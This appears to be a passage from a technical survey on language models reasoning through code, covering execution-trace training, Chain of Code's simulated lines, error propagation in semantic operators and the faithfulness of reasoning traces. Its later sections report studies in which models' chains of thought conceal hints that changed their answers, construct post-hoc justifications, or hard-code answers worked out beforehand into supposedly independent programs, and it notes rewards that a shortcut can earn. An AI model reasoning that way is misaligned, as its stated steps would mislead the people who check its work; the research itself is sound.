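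The last mistake, copying the result incorrectly, would be hard to catch in Chain of Code. The parser reads the state that the model writes, so the error would enter the program even if all the reasoning before it was right.

Exact tools help with such mistakes, as the gap between simulated and executed code in the three-route study would suggest. When Abdollahi and colleagues gave the models a tool for the cases they had failed because of calculation errors, the models got 58% of those cases right. Their study examined the reasoning only when the final answer was wrong, so it does not show how often models reached a correct answer through faulty steps.

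### Training on execution traces

Python has a built-in feature that reports each line as it runs, along with the variables at that point, so software can record execution traces automatically and in huge numbers. Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models on traces in 2021, and Code World Model (CWM), released by Meta's FAIR laboratory in 2025, applied the idea on a far larger scale. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (Beck, Gehring and colleagues, 2026) reports that CWM has 32 billion parameters and learned from traces of more than 120 million functions, 21,000 runnable software projects, and 262,000 solutions to contest problems. CWM can predict a program's execution line by line.

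Training on traces greatly improves a model's ability to predict output. In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, cited by Chen, Bucur and colleagues, adding Python traces to the training data raised the score for predicting CRUXEval outputs from 44.6% to 73.9%. It did not improve the score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can solve problems in real software projects and where the score went from 18.6% to 18.4%.

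#### Jumping to a later line

Beck and colleagues trained models to imitate a debugger, a tool that lets a programmer pause a program and look at its variables. Given the code and the program's current state, the model predicts the state after a command, such as moving to the next line, running to the end of the function or running to a chosen line. After they fine-tuned CWM on 50 billion tokens of such data, it predicted the next state with more than 90% accuracy for the main commands.

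This model predicts a CRUXEval output in a single jump, without writing out the states in between. It scored 83.2% when the command included the line at which the function would return, and 77.9% when it did not. The original CWM scored 58.1% using its own line-by-line format. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on the debugger data scored 57.7% when the command included the return line.

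The models nearly always predicted which line would come next, and most of their errors were in the values of variables. Accuracy also fell as a jump skipped more of the run, so jumping does not avoid accumulating errors. Skipping steps gives a model fewer chances to make a mistake than writing out every step, but each prediction has to cover more of the computation.

#### Explaining execution in words

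In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) had another model turn recorded traces into explanations in ordinary language, then discarded any with the wrong final output. This left about 80 million explanations for general Python functions and 115,000 for contest solutions. An explanation can leave out detail, for instance by summarizing a loop as reversing a string instead of going through every letter.

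Fine-tuning on data that included these explanations raised CRUXEval output scores from 48.5% to 75.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 37.5% to 68.0% for the 3B version. The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model predicted the output of contest solutions and received a reward of +1 for a correct prediction and -1 for a wrong one. After this stage, the 7B model predicted 79.7% and 77.3% of outputs correctly on two sets of contest solutions. With the same reinforcement learning but without the explanations, it scored 75.7% and 71.8%. The reward depends only on the predicted output, so a shortcut that produces the right output receives the same reward as a careful simulation that does.

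Maimon and colleagues gave CWM additional training so that it could check its own code when running it would be slow or impossible. The model writes a solution, predicts its output on a few tests with known answers, and revises the code if the predictions do not match those answers. It solved 63.2% of one set of contest problems, compared with 60.8% for a version trained only to write solutions and 65.3% for a version that could see the results of real execution.

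Simulation therefore gave about half the benefit of running the code, but only after training. When Qwen3-32B followed the same procedure without training, the share of problems it solved fell by 10.6 percentage points, partly because it predicted the outputs badly. Even the trained models have trouble with demanding calculations, such as multiplying large numbers or computing logarithms, which an interpreter can do instantly.

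### What carries over to simulated lines

Some of the lines that Chain of Code hands to the model are ordinary code rather than semantic. For example, a program might call `median([7, 3, 9])` without loading the library that contains `median`. The call has a definite answer, 7, which Python would have returned with the library loaded. Scores for execution prediction apply fairly directly to such a line. Conditions are also better than in most of the tests, because the model has to simulate only one line and can start from values that Python has computed.

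Even a simple-looking line of code can require a lot of computation. Claude Sonnet 4 failed on a program that called `hashlib.md5`, a function that scrambles text into a fixed-length code through a long series of exact operations. A model is very unlikely to predict the result of such a call.

The scores apply less well to a line with a bug. In an execution test, the correct prediction for the misnamed lookup `objects["peach"]` is that Python will raise an exception. Abdollahi and colleagues tested this with invalid inputs, and the best model recognised 98.2% of them in one set of programs. In Chain of Code, Python has already raised the exception, and the model has to work out what the line was supposed to do, which execution tests do not measure.

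The results on intermediate values matter most for designs in which the model simulates the whole program, such as CoGEX and Think-and-Execute, because the model can make an error on any line. Even GPT-5.6 Sol got the variables right in only about two thirds of the hard cases. In interleaved execution, the model simulates fewer lines and so has fewer chances to make an error. If it were right on 99% of lines, it would get all 6 simulated lines of the fruit program right about 94% of the time, compared with 78% if it had to simulate all 25 lines.

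None of these tests measures how well a model judges `is_fruit("pepper")`, because their correct answers come from an interpreter, and no interpreter can run that line. The tests reflect how closely a model follows the code, which is why La Malfa and colleagues removed names that hinted at what their functions did. A semantic line has no code to follow, so the model has to rely on the function's name and whatever else is in its context. It could track every variable in the fruit program correctly and still count the pepper as a fruit.

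## How wrong answers from semantic lines spread through exact code

If the model judges the pepper to be a fruit, Python adds it to the total and returns 8 without raising an exception. The addition is exact, but the answer is one too high. The effect of a wrong judgement depends on the lines that use it.

### What counts as a correct judgement

No interpreter can supply the correct result of `is_sarcastic("you don't say")`, so someone has to choose another standard.

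Usually, several people label each sentence, and the majority label counts as correct. But people often disagree about sarcasm, so a model's accuracy depends partly on who labelled the sentences and what instructions they had.

*When Plans Change Answers* (Kim, 2026) formally defines the correct result of a database query that contains such judgements. It is the result the query would return if every judgement gave its intended answer, which depends only on the text being judged. Under this definition, all errors come from the judgements and none from the exact operations. Kim accepts that nobody can observe the correct result in practice.

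Another standard is consistency, meaning that the model gives the same answer when it receives the same input again. Researchers can measure this without any labels, but as Liu (2026) points out in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, a model can also make the same mistake every time. Inconsistency causes problems of its own in a program:

```
if is_sarcastic(s):
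    sarcastic.append(s)
if not is_sarcastic(s):
    sincere.append(s)
```

This code calls the model twice, so a sentence could end up in both lists or in neither. Storing the first result in a variable prevents this.

A judgement should also be stable when irrelevant context changes. One test is to rename the program's variables and see whether any answers change. Deciding what other context is irrelevant is harder. "Lovely weather" may be sarcastic if the sentence before it describes a storm. Even the number of sarcastic sentences so far is some evidence, because a writer who has been sarcastic seven times may well be sarcastic again.

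### Counting sarcastic sentences

Suppose a program checks 20 sentences and counts the sarcastic ones:

```
count = 0
for s in sentences:
    flag = is_sarcastic(s)
    if flag:
        count += 1
answer = count
```

Each call is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not the sentence is sarcastic, and the errors are independent. The results depend on how many sentences really are sarcastic:

| | 10 of 20 sarcastic | 2 of 20 sarcastic |
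|---|---|---|
| Chance that all 20 judgements are right | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Chance that the count is right | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Chance that the count is too high | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Expected count | 10 | 2.8 |

If a model judges 20 sentences for sarcasm and each judgement independently has a 0.95 chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 0.36. The count of sarcastic sentences is right more often than that, because missing one sarcastic sentence and wrongly flagging a sincere one leaves the total unchanged.

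If ten of the 20 sentences are sarcastic, the model is as likely to miss a sarcastic sentence as to flag a sincere one. If two are sarcastic, it has 18 chances to flag a sincere sentence and 2 to miss a sarcastic one. On average it finds 1.9 of the 2 and wrongly adds 0.9, so the average count is 2.8 instead of 2.

The overcount persists in longer texts. If 200 of 2,000 sentences are sarcastic, the expected count is 280, with random variation of only about 10. A programmer who knows the error rate can correct the count by subtracting 5% of the number of sentences and dividing the result by 0.9, which turns 2.8 back into 2. But this correction works only on average, and estimating the error rate requires labelled examples.

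### Thresholds, maximums and branches

A wrong judgement changes a count by one. Other operations can turn the same mistake into a much larger error or remove it altogether.

*Exactness at Inference* gives a way to bound the effect. In a chain of computations, each stage k adds an error of at most ε_k and multiplies any error it receives by at most L_k. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) shows that the final error is then at most:

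```
sum over all stages k of:  ε_k × L_(k+1) × L_(k+2) × ... × L_n
```

A line that Python runs has an ε of zero, so it adds no error of its own, but its L can be large. Adding a number to a total has an L of 1, while multiplying the total by a price of 40 has an L of 40. A threshold on a continuous score has no finite L, because a tiny change in the score can flip the result.

Suppose the program flags an essay if it has at least three sarcastic sentences. It wrongly flags an essay with two 57% of the time. If the threshold were six, the rate would be only about 1%, because the model would have to mislabel several sentences as sarcastic.

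When a program takes a maximum, such as by scoring every sentence for sarcasm and returning the one with the highest score, overrating one sentence can make the answer wrong even if the other scores are perfect. A single error can also change the result when the program checks whether any sentence is sarcastic. It would wrongly report sarcasm about 64% of the time in an essay that has none, but would almost never be wrong about an essay with ten sarcastic sentences.

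When a program branches on a model's answer, an error in that answer can affect everything that follows. A program might call `is_satire(essay)` and use the answer to decide whether to take the essay's claims literally. If the answer is wrong, the program takes the wrong path even if every later judgement is right. The lines on the correct path never run, so they leave no values to check.

*Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes ProFees, a medical billing system with this structure. A model judges several elements of a visit, and a fixed decision tree turns those judgments into a billing code. Because the model can give different answers for identical inputs, ProFees runs it several times and takes a majority vote on each element before applying the decision tree.

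### Errors that occur together

The calculations for the 20 sentences assume that errors are independent, which is doubtful because the same model makes every call. If the model tends to take understatement literally, it may miss nearly every sarcastic remark by a writer who relies on understatement.

In an extreme case, the model could get every sentence wrong in 5% of essays and every sentence right in the rest. Each call would still have a 5% error rate, but the chance that all 20 judgements are right would be 0.95 instead of 0.36. For essays with two sarcastic sentences, the program would return 2 in 95% of cases and 18 in the other 5%. The expected count would still be 2.8, because expected counts add up whether or not errors are independent. For essays with ten sarcastic sentences, the program would always return 10, even when all 20 judgements were wrong.

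In Chain of Code, errors can also be linked because the model sees its earlier answers at each call, so an early mistake could serve as an example for later answers. If the model does the addition as well as the sarcasm judgment in a line such as `count += is_sarcastic(s)`, an addition error carries over into every later total.

Some database methods deliberately share answers between items. *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering* (2026) describes one, called CSV, that groups similar documents, has a model label a few from each group, and gives the majority label to the rest. If that label is wrong for the group, the error spreads to documents the model never labeled.

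Dependence also matters when a program applies several judgements to the same item. Suppose each of two filters keeps 95% of the items it should keep. Kim multiplies the two rates to get 90.25% surviving both, which assumes the filters' errors are independent. The true figure could be from 90%, if the filters miss different items, to 95%, if they miss the same ones. *The Stretto Execution Engine for Semantic Data Systems* (2026) avoids the assumption by running the same sample through every filter and counting the errors in the combined output.

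### Wrong values, wrong types and unreadable replies

A wrong value is the hardest kind of error to notice. If `is_sarcastic` returns `False` for a sarcastic sentence, Python uses the value normally because it has the right type.

A value can also have the wrong type, such as the text "no" instead of `False`. Python treats any non-empty text as true in an `if` statement, so the counting program would add one for every "no". Adding "no" directly to a number would raise an exception. In Chain of Code, the model would then simulate the addition, which Python could have done exactly if the value had the right type.

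An unreadable reply, such as "It depends on the tone", gives the program no value to use. The program can ask again, stop or apply a default. If the default is `False`, unreadable replies lower the count just as missed sarcasm does. The choice also affects measured accuracy, so Liu includes a rule for invalid replies in the definition of a correct response.

A simple type check can catch the text "no" and the unreadable reply, but not a wrong `False`.

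### Guarantees for judged filters

Database researchers have studied these errors more systematically than code-reasoning researchers have. They use semantic operators, which apply an instruction in ordinary language to the rows of a table. A semantic filter keeps the rows that a model judges to match a description, and a semantic join pairs rows from two tables when the model judges that the pair matches a description.

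Patel, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Operators*, built a system called LOTUS around these operators. Having a strong model judge every row is expensive, so LOTUS can use a cheaper procedure for a filter:

1. A small model scores every row by how likely it is to match.
2. The strong model labels a sample of rows.
3. LOTUS uses the sample to set an upper and a lower threshold.
4. It keeps rows that score above the upper threshold, drops those below the lower one, and asks the strong model about the rest.

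In LOTUS, the user sets targets for precision (the share of returned rows that belong in the result) and recall (the share of rows belonging in the result that are returned), as well as the maximum probability of missing either target. With both targets at 0.9 and a maximum failure probability of 0.2, at least 80% of runs should meet both targets.

The targets are relative to what the strong model would have returned if it had judged every row. They do not promise agreement with people or with the facts. The difference is clear in a test on 1,000 claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. LOTUS scored 91.2% when the strong model judged every claim and 91.0% with the cheaper procedure. The guarantee concerns the loss of 0.2 points, not the 8.8% of claims that the full procedure got wrong. (Some of those errors may come from the search for evidence rather than the judgement.)

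The statistics behind the guarantee can also fail. LOTUS sets its thresholds with a method based on SUPG, whose guarantee holds exactly only as the sample size approaches infinity. Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025), in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, found cases where SUPG missed its target more than 75% of the time, though its stated failure probability was 10%. The guarantee of their own method, BARGAIN, holds for samples of any size. In 50 trials of LOTUS on the fact-checking task, the failure rate stayed below the configured one, so the problem does not appear on every dataset.

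BARGAIN also defines accuracy as agreement with the more expensive model. *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (2026) likewise takes the strong model's judgement as the correct label. *PROBE* (2026) defines a filter's output by a model's labels but does not assume that they are true, and uses separate benchmark labels to score the results.

Benchmarks can measure the final result instead of each judgement. *SemBench* (2025) has 55 queries over text, images and audio. According to *Prune First, Decide Fast* (2026), SemBench scores filters and joins with F1, and some other queries with 1/(1 + relative error). Under the second formula, a count that is one too high would score 0.67 if the correct count is 2 and 0.91 if it is 10.

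A guarantee on recall alone does not ensure an accurate count. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026) gives the example of a filter with 95% recall and 30% precision, which causes "biased counts" in later steps. If 100 rows belonged in the result, the filter would find 95 of them but return about 317 rows.

### Asking the model again

A majority vote over repeated calls helps only if the errors vary from one call to the next, so it can't correct sentences the model always gets wrong. Suppose the model has a 95% chance of judging each sentence correctly, and its calls are independent. A vote of three raises this to 99.3%, and the chance of judging all 20 sentences correctly rises from 36% to 86%.

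Liu shows that a vote of three can change accuracy by at most half the rate at which one of two calls is right and the other wrong. For Qwen2.5-7B at a low temperature, which makes output less random, this rate was about 0.6% on a task that asked whether a sentence answered a question, so a vote of three could add at most about 0.3 percentage points. In Liu's direct tests of this model, a vote of five never added more than 0.17 points.

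Voting helped models more when their answers varied. When Llama 3.1-8B judged whether two questions were duplicates, five votes raised its accuracy by 2.57 points at a high temperature but lowered it by 0.06 at a low one. The high temperature also made single answers less accurate, so some of the gain only offset that loss. These were small open models, and larger ones may behave differently.

Agreement between runs can be more useful for deciding which answers to trust than for choosing an answer by majority vote. In tests of agents, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that a majority vote of three runs raised accuracy by 0 to 2 points. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed raised it by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. A counting program cannot simply leave out the sentences on which runs disagree,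 though it could report a range instead of a single number.

A stronger model can correct mistakes that a weaker one repeats every time. If its error rate were 1% instead of 5%, the chance that all 20 judgements are right would rise from 0.36 to 0.82. If two of the 20 sentences were sarcastic, the expected count would fall from 2.8 to 2.16.

### Where a stronger model helps most

If a program can make only a few calls to a stronger model, it should use them on judgements that have a large effect on the result. Kim gives the example of a retailer that wants to find every order for any product reported in a review to have caught fire. A weaker model estimates the probability that each review reports a fire, and the program keeps reviews that score at least 0.5. A join then finds all the orders for the products in those reviews.

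| Review | Probability of reporting a fire | Orders for the product | Decision | Expected wrong or missing orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 2 | Keep | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 40 | Keep | 4 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 5 | Keep | 2 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 100 | Drop | 30 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 3 | Drop | 0.15 |

If the probabilities are accurate, expected recall is 88% for reviews but only 58% for orders. Almost all the expected missing orders come from review 4. The cheap model is less certain about review 3, but an error there affects only five orders. Asking a perfect judge about review 4 would raise expected recall for orders to 99.8%, while asking about review 3 would leave it at 58%. Kim tested the approach in simulations, not on a real database system.

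A stronger model used as the judge can still get the most important judgement wrong. Suppose reviews 1, 2 and 4 really report fires, so a correct program should find 142 orders, but the judge rejects review 4. A program that matched all of the judge's answers would have 100% recall relative to the judge but find only 42 of the 142 orders.

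## What simulated lines do to the claim that the answer follows from the stated steps

If a program counts a pepper as a fruit, its answer is wrong but still follows from the stated steps, and a reader can trace the error to the line that included the pepper. Lyu and colleagues built Faithful CoT around this property. It holds for any program that an interpreter runs from start to finish, but it is harder to claim when a language model simulates some of the lines.

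### The argument for programs that run in full

The argument has three premises:

1. The interpreter receives the program and nothing else, so it never sees the question.
2. It computes its output from the program by fixed rules.
3. The user receives that output as the answer, and nothing changes it on the way.

When an interpreter runs the whole program, the question, the model's training data and any guess the model made beforehand can affect the answer only through what the program contains. If someone edits the PAL-style fruit program to list four plums instead of three, Python returns 8, even though the question still mentions three plums. In a free-form chain of thought, the same edit might not change the answer, because the model can still read the question.

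Some systems do not meet the condition that nothing changes the output. In the last step of *Logic-LM*, either fixed rules or a language model turns the solver's output back into ordinary language. When Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 without worked examples, they passed Python's output back to the model, which then produced the final answer and could give a different one from the program's.

The argument also applies to the program as a whole, not to each line. For example, a program might look up the price of every fruit and never use the prices. Those lines don't affect the answer, although a reader can see this by tracing the variables.

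### Why the model wrote that program

The argument starts from a finished program and does not explain why the model wrote it. The one-line program `answer = 7` meets all three premises, but the model must have worked out or remembered the 7 before writing the line.

Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, looked for this in three reasoning models. The problems included finding a meeting time that suits everyone and solving logic puzzles. The researchers prompted the models to write a program that finds the solution and to leave the solving to the program. They then had another language model label the reasoning before each of 2,000 programs. Its labels agreed with reference labels 90% to 98% of the time, though the reference samples were small.

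In 85% of cases, the model had begun to solve the problem itself, and in 77% it had reached a complete answer. Most programs then searched for the answer afresh, but 163 of the 1,791 that ran (9%) reused at least part of the answer from the reasoning. Of these, 47 simply printed the answer, 88 hard-coded some of its decisions, and 28 searched in a way that would lead to it.

Programs that printed the earlier answer passed on its errors. When that answer was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed it was correct, compared with 32% of the 84 programs that did their own search. When it was right, programs of every kind were correct at least 93% of the time, so checking the outputs would not reveal which kind a program was. Even an independent search gave limited protection, since 37 of those 84 programs produced the same wrong answer as the reasoning. The model may have misunderstood the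 problem in the same way both times.

Amonkar and colleagues found an effective remedy for two kinds of scheduling problem. They replaced names, times and places with placeholders such as `Person1`, and gave the program the real values only when it ran. This reduced the amount of text in which the models solved the problem themselves by 97%, without lowering accuracy. Warnings in the prompt reduced it by only about a quarter.

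For the fruit question, this would mean hiding the list of objects while the model writes the program. The model could no longer leave out the pepper in advance and would have to write a call such as `is_fruit(name)`. Placeholders can stop a model from answering early, but on a semantic question they only delay the judgement until the program runs.

### Evidence on free-form chains

In free-form chains of thought, the answer is less closely tied to the stated steps. Two studies from 2023 showed this, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and these influenced the models' answers but did not appear in the chains. Lanham and colleagues changed the chains, for example by cutting them short or adding mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task.

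Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models. He added hints to 498 multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. In those cases, between 39.7% and 89.9% of the reasoning chains acknowledged the hint, depending on the model. These figures depend partly on what counts as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

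The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which frontier models contradicted themselves. A model might answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?"

In *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), Shen, Wang and colleagues had experts label more than 1,000 chains from four models. Of the 790 chains with a correct answer, the experts judged 185 (nearly a quarter) unfaithful. They had to rely on visible signs such as skipped steps, because nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning directly.

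Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought*, read 50 chains from each of several datasets. On two sets of logic puzzles, Llama 3.1-8B reached the right answer after a wrong chain in 7 cases on one set and 17 on the other. Their analysis suggests that the model took information missing from the chain directly from the question. A model that simulates a line in Chain of Code could do the same because it receives the question, which an interpreter never does.

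### Three questions about a simulated line

When Python fails on `is_fruit("pepper")` and the model supplies `False`, the interpreter no longer computes the whole answer by fixed rules. Some of the original argument may still hold, and three questions show how much:

- Does the answer depend on the value that the model returned?
- Does that value depend only on the function's name and its stated inputs? If so, the step is modular.
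- Can a reader see how the model reached its judgement?

| Design | Answer depends on returned values | Values depend only on stated inputs | Judgement is visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Code, interleaved | Yes, unless the model states the answer itself after an error | Not guaranteed | Only as far as the model explains it |
| Model simulates the whole program | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Only as far as the model explains it |
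| Explicit call that sends only its arguments | Yes, if the program computes the answer | Yes | Only as far as the model explains it |

#### Whether the answer depends on the value

In interleaved execution, Python continues with whatever value the model returned, so the model cannot judge that the pepper is a fruit and then leave it out of the total.

Under Chain of Code's answer fallback, the answer no longer has to follow from the stated steps. After an irrecoverable error, the model generates the answer directly, with the question in its context, and that answer may not depend on any value the run has produced.

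The claim that the answer follows from the stated steps is also weaker when a simulated line takes an earlier result as input. In the program that finds the holiday 314 days after Valentine's Day, Python computes the date as 24 December, and the model then simulates `answer = get_holiday(day2)`. The answer depends on what the model returns for this line, but what it returns may not depend on the date, because the model can also read the original question and could answer from that.

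When a model simulates the whole program, it does not have to use any intermediate value. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes a similar problem in ordinary chains of thought: models make a mistake in the written steps and correct it without writing down the correction, so a reader who followed the steps literally would not reach the model's answer. A simulated program trace can have the same defect, as with the coin that CoGEX recorded as "heads" after every flip.

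#### Whether the value depends only on the stated inputs

In Chain of Code, a model simulating the line `object_is_fruit = is_fruit(object)` sees the question, the earlier lines and the history of the program state, although the line passes only one word to the function. If the model has recalled from training that the answer is 7, it could reach the plums with a total of 4 and return `True` because that gives the expected answer. Shen and colleagues use the term post-hoc reasoning for steps that a model constructs to justify an answer it has already settled on. In a program with simulated lines, a model could do this through a series of separate judgements.

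Another program in the Chain of Code paper shows how easily one judgement could influence the next. The question is who "they" refers to in this sentence: "The homeowner asked the inspector if the house they had purchased was structurally sound." The program calls `can_pronoun_refer_to_noun` once for the homeowner and once for the inspector. It picks a person if only that person fits, and otherwise picks the option "ambiguous".

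The model returned `True` for the homeowner, and the program's answer was the homeowner, so the value for the inspector must have been `False`. When the model evaluated the inspector, its context included the three options and its own `True`. It may have evaluated the inspector separately, as the program implies. Or it may have compared the two, picked the homeowner as more likely, and returned the value that produced that answer. Comparing them is a sensible way to interpret a pronoun, but it isn't the procedure the program describes.

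#### Whether the judgement is visible

Even a perfectly modular call can hide the reasoning behind its value. The trace records that the model returned `False` for the pepper, but not whether it used a cook's or a botanist's definition.

The program that picks the film most similar to four others has a much larger gap, because nearly all the reasoning happens in one call, `get_most_similar_movie(choices, liked, details, ret_type="str")`. Its inputs are the four options, the four films in the question, and the genres and years that the model supplied earlier. Together with the function's name, these contain almost everything in the question. The call is therefore close to modular, but only because hardly any information is left outside its inputs for the model to use.

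The model returned *The Lion King*. The argument `details` suggests that the model compared genres and years, but these don't obviously favour an animated musical. *Lamerica*, an Italian drama among the other options, came out in 1994, the same year as *The Lion King*. Fame would better explain the answer, since the four films in the question (*Batman*, *The Mask*, *The Fugitive* and *Pretty Woman*) were all Hollywood hits, but the program has no line about fame. The model may have used fame or something else.

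In the limiting case, the whole program is one line:

```
answer = solve(question)
```

Suppose a program passes the question to a function called `solve` and returns the result. Python can't run `solve`, so the model supplies the value. The answer depends entirely on that value, and the call is modular because the question is its stated input. But the model has still answered the question directly. A program can therefore pass the tests for dependence and modularity without showing any reasoning, so how much it explains depends on how much work it does outside the simulated calls.

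If the model reasons in ordinary language before it returns a value, the reader gets an explanation of the judgement. That explanation is a free-form chain of thought inside the call, so the evidence that such chains can be unfaithful also applies to it.

### Program Trace Prompting

In *Watch Your Steps* (2024), Cohen and Cohen developed a way to test whether a step uses only its stated inputs. Their method, Program Trace Prompting, has the model write out a record of function calls without any interpreter. It turns an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt into a prompt about a Python program in four steps:

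1. A person writes a small program that follows the same reasoning as the worked examples in the original prompt. It only has to work for those examples, so a function such as `sport_for` can look up its results in a short dictionary.
2. Python runs this program and records each function call with its inputs and output.
3. The prompt shows the model these traces, along with the name, description and input and output types of each function. The code inside the functions stays hidden.
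4. Given a new question, the model predicts the trace that the program would print, including the final answer.

One task asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible. For "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown", a simplified trace looks like this:

| Function | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| `analyze_sentence` | the whole sentence | "Santi Cazorla", "scored a touchdown" |
| `sport_for` | "Santi Cazorla" | "soccer" |
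| `sport_for` | "scored a touchdown" | "American football and rugby" |
| `consistent_sports` | the two sports above | `False` |

The final answer is "no". The original program covers only the players and actions in its examples, so the model must supply the knowledge needed for a new sentence.

Cohen and Cohen wrote prompts for all 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard and tested them mainly on a 2024 Sonnet model from Anthropic. Program Trace Prompting averaged 86.4%, compared with 85.5% for chain of thought. It did significantly better on three tasks and significantly worse on two, so the stricter format had little effect on overall accuracy. Many smaller models did worse with it than with chain of thought.

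The traces were also easy for software to read. The model called only functions that the prompt had introduced, and more than 99% of its calls were well formed.

#### Local and non-local errors

Because each step has a name, inputs and an output, Cohen and Cohen could look for where a trace went wrong. A local error is a step with an incorrect output, for example if `sport_for` returns "rugby" for Santi Cazorla. In a non-local error, each step is correct for its inputs, but the model combines the steps incorrectly. For example, `sport_for` might correctly return "soccer", but the model passes "rugby" to `consistent_sports`.

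The researchers took 30 questions per task and read the traces that ended in a wrong answer, which were 11.7% of all traces. Local errors accounted for 77.8% of these and non-local errors for 22.2%. More than 80% of the non-local errors came from three tasks: closing brackets, recognising shapes from drawing instructions, and judging whether arguments are valid.

The length of a trace was almost uncorrelated with the rate of non-local errors (0.04). The rate correlated more strongly (0.51) with how much the sequence of steps varied between questions in a task. Questions about sport need nearly the same sequence of functions each time, while the sequence for closing brackets varies far more. Cohen and Cohen suggest that models have trouble learning a complicated procedure from a few examples.

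In interleaved execution, Python carries values from one line to the next, so it cannot pass "rugby" when the variable holds "soccer". It can still run a program whose steps are wrong. The model can also make a local error on any line it simulates, and local errors were already the more common type.

### Testing whether a step is modular

In a program trace, let f_i be the name of the function at step i, x_i its inputs and y_i its output. The model can base y_i on anything that comes earlier in the trace, as well as on f_i and x_i. The step is modular if the earlier material makes no difference:

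```
P(y_i | f_i, x_i)  =  P(y_i | f_1...f_i, x_1...x_i, y_1...y_(i-1))
```

The left side is the probability of each possible output when the model has only the function's name and inputs. The right side is the probability when it has the whole trace so far, which begins with the original question. If the two are equal for every output, the rest of the trace has no effect on the step.

Modularity does not imply accuracy. A step that calls every pepper a fruit, whatever the context, is perfectly modular.

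Nobody can calculate these probabilities for all possible traces, so Cohen and Cohen used an experiment instead:

1. Take a complete trace and choose a step.
2. Give the model only that step's function name and inputs, with the usual examples and descriptions, and record the new output.
3. Put the new output in place of the old one and delete everything after it.
4. Have the model write the rest of the trace.
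5. Repeat this for many questions, then compare the new traces with the originals.

If the step is modular, the new traces should resemble the old ones apart from random variation. The researchers compared the accuracy of the final answers, the number of steps and the sequence of function names. Stopping and restarting a trace could itself change the result, so they also ran a control in which the model continued from the same point with the old output left in place.

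#### A step with a missing input

To see what a clearly non-modular step looks like, Cohen and Cohen removed the first input from `consistent_sports`, so the function received only one of the two sports it had to compare. Accuracy was 98.4%, compared with 97.4% for the normal version, even though nobody could make the comparison reliably from the stated input alone. The model read the missing sport from earlier in the trace.

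When the model ran the step in isolation, where it could not see the other sport, its output matched the original only 56.8% of the time, which is low for a function that returns `True` or `False`. Even so, accuracy on the final answers was 97.4%.

In the traces, the model often added a second call to `consistent_sports` after the isolated call gave a bad result. The model could see the whole trace during the second call, so it got the right result and used that for the answer. The average number of steps rose from 4.30 to 4.65. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the step worked, even though its stated input was insufficient.

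#### How common the problem was

The test on ordinary prompts was more encouraging. Cohen and Cohen chose 25 steps from the 12 language tasks that were prone to local errors. By their count, only 3 showed a significant change when the model had to run them in isolation.

Two of these steps come from a task on finding translation errors. The third comes from the task on valid arguments, and its result is unclear because restarting the trace may have caused the change. Changes in accuracy alone would not have revealed any of the three. The steps with no significant change include `is_sarcastic`, `sport_for` and the normal version of `consistent_sports`.

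In the more algorithmic tasks, ordinary Python code could supply the correct output for 16 steps. The model's average accuracy on these steps was 97.5% within a full trace and 91.0% in isolation. One step, which simplifies expressions with "not", was non-modular, and another probably was. Isolating a step can reduce accuracy, much as a separate `is_fruit` function may lose the information that a botanist is asking.

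The language-task result may not hold for Chain of Code and would need to be tested there. People designed the steps in the language-task prompts and could give each function the inputs it needed, whereas in Chain of Code the model invents functions as it writes the program and may leave something out. Cohen and Cohen also acknowledge that their test can show that a step is non-modular, but that a result of no significant change may only mean the sample was too small.

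### Whether a fixed program allows the same repair

In Program Trace Prompting, the model chooses each step as it writes, so it can add a call when an earlier result looks wrong. In Chain of Code, the model finishes the program before Python starts to run it. If the program contains one call to `consistent_sports`, the model cannot add another during the run.

Suppose that such a program has the same missing input:

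```
sport1 = sport_for(player)
sport2 = sport_for(action)
ok     = consistent_sports(sport2)
answer = "yes" if ok else "no"
```

If the model ran the third line in isolation, it would have to guess. Python would use that guess on the last line, and nothing could correct it. Explicit calls also isolate the line if they send only the stated inputs. The resulting drop in accuracy would at least alert a programmer to the missing input.

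In Chain of Code, the model sees the history of the program state when it simulates the line, so it can find the value of `sport1` there and return the right result on the first attempt. This repair happens inside the call and adds no step to the trace. Committing to the program in advance therefore prevents the visible repair that Cohen and Cohen found but still allows hidden repair.

The model might also compensate for an earlier error when it simulates a later line. In the Valentine's Day program, a wrong value for `day1` would make Python compute the wrong date. When the model simulates `get_holiday(day2)`, it could use the question to correct for the wrong date and still answer "Christmas Eve". The trace would then show a wrong date followed by the right holiday. This kind of correction is impossible when Python runs all the remaining lines, as it does after the last call to `is_fruit`.

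The model might also change a variable that the simulated line doesn't assign, because it writes a new program state for each line it simulates, and Li and colleagues describe no rule that limits it to the variable on that line. A model that had misjudged the apple could in principle correct `num_fruits` while simulating the line about the pepper. None of the printed traces shows this, and software could prevent it by accepting a new value only for the variable that the line assigns.

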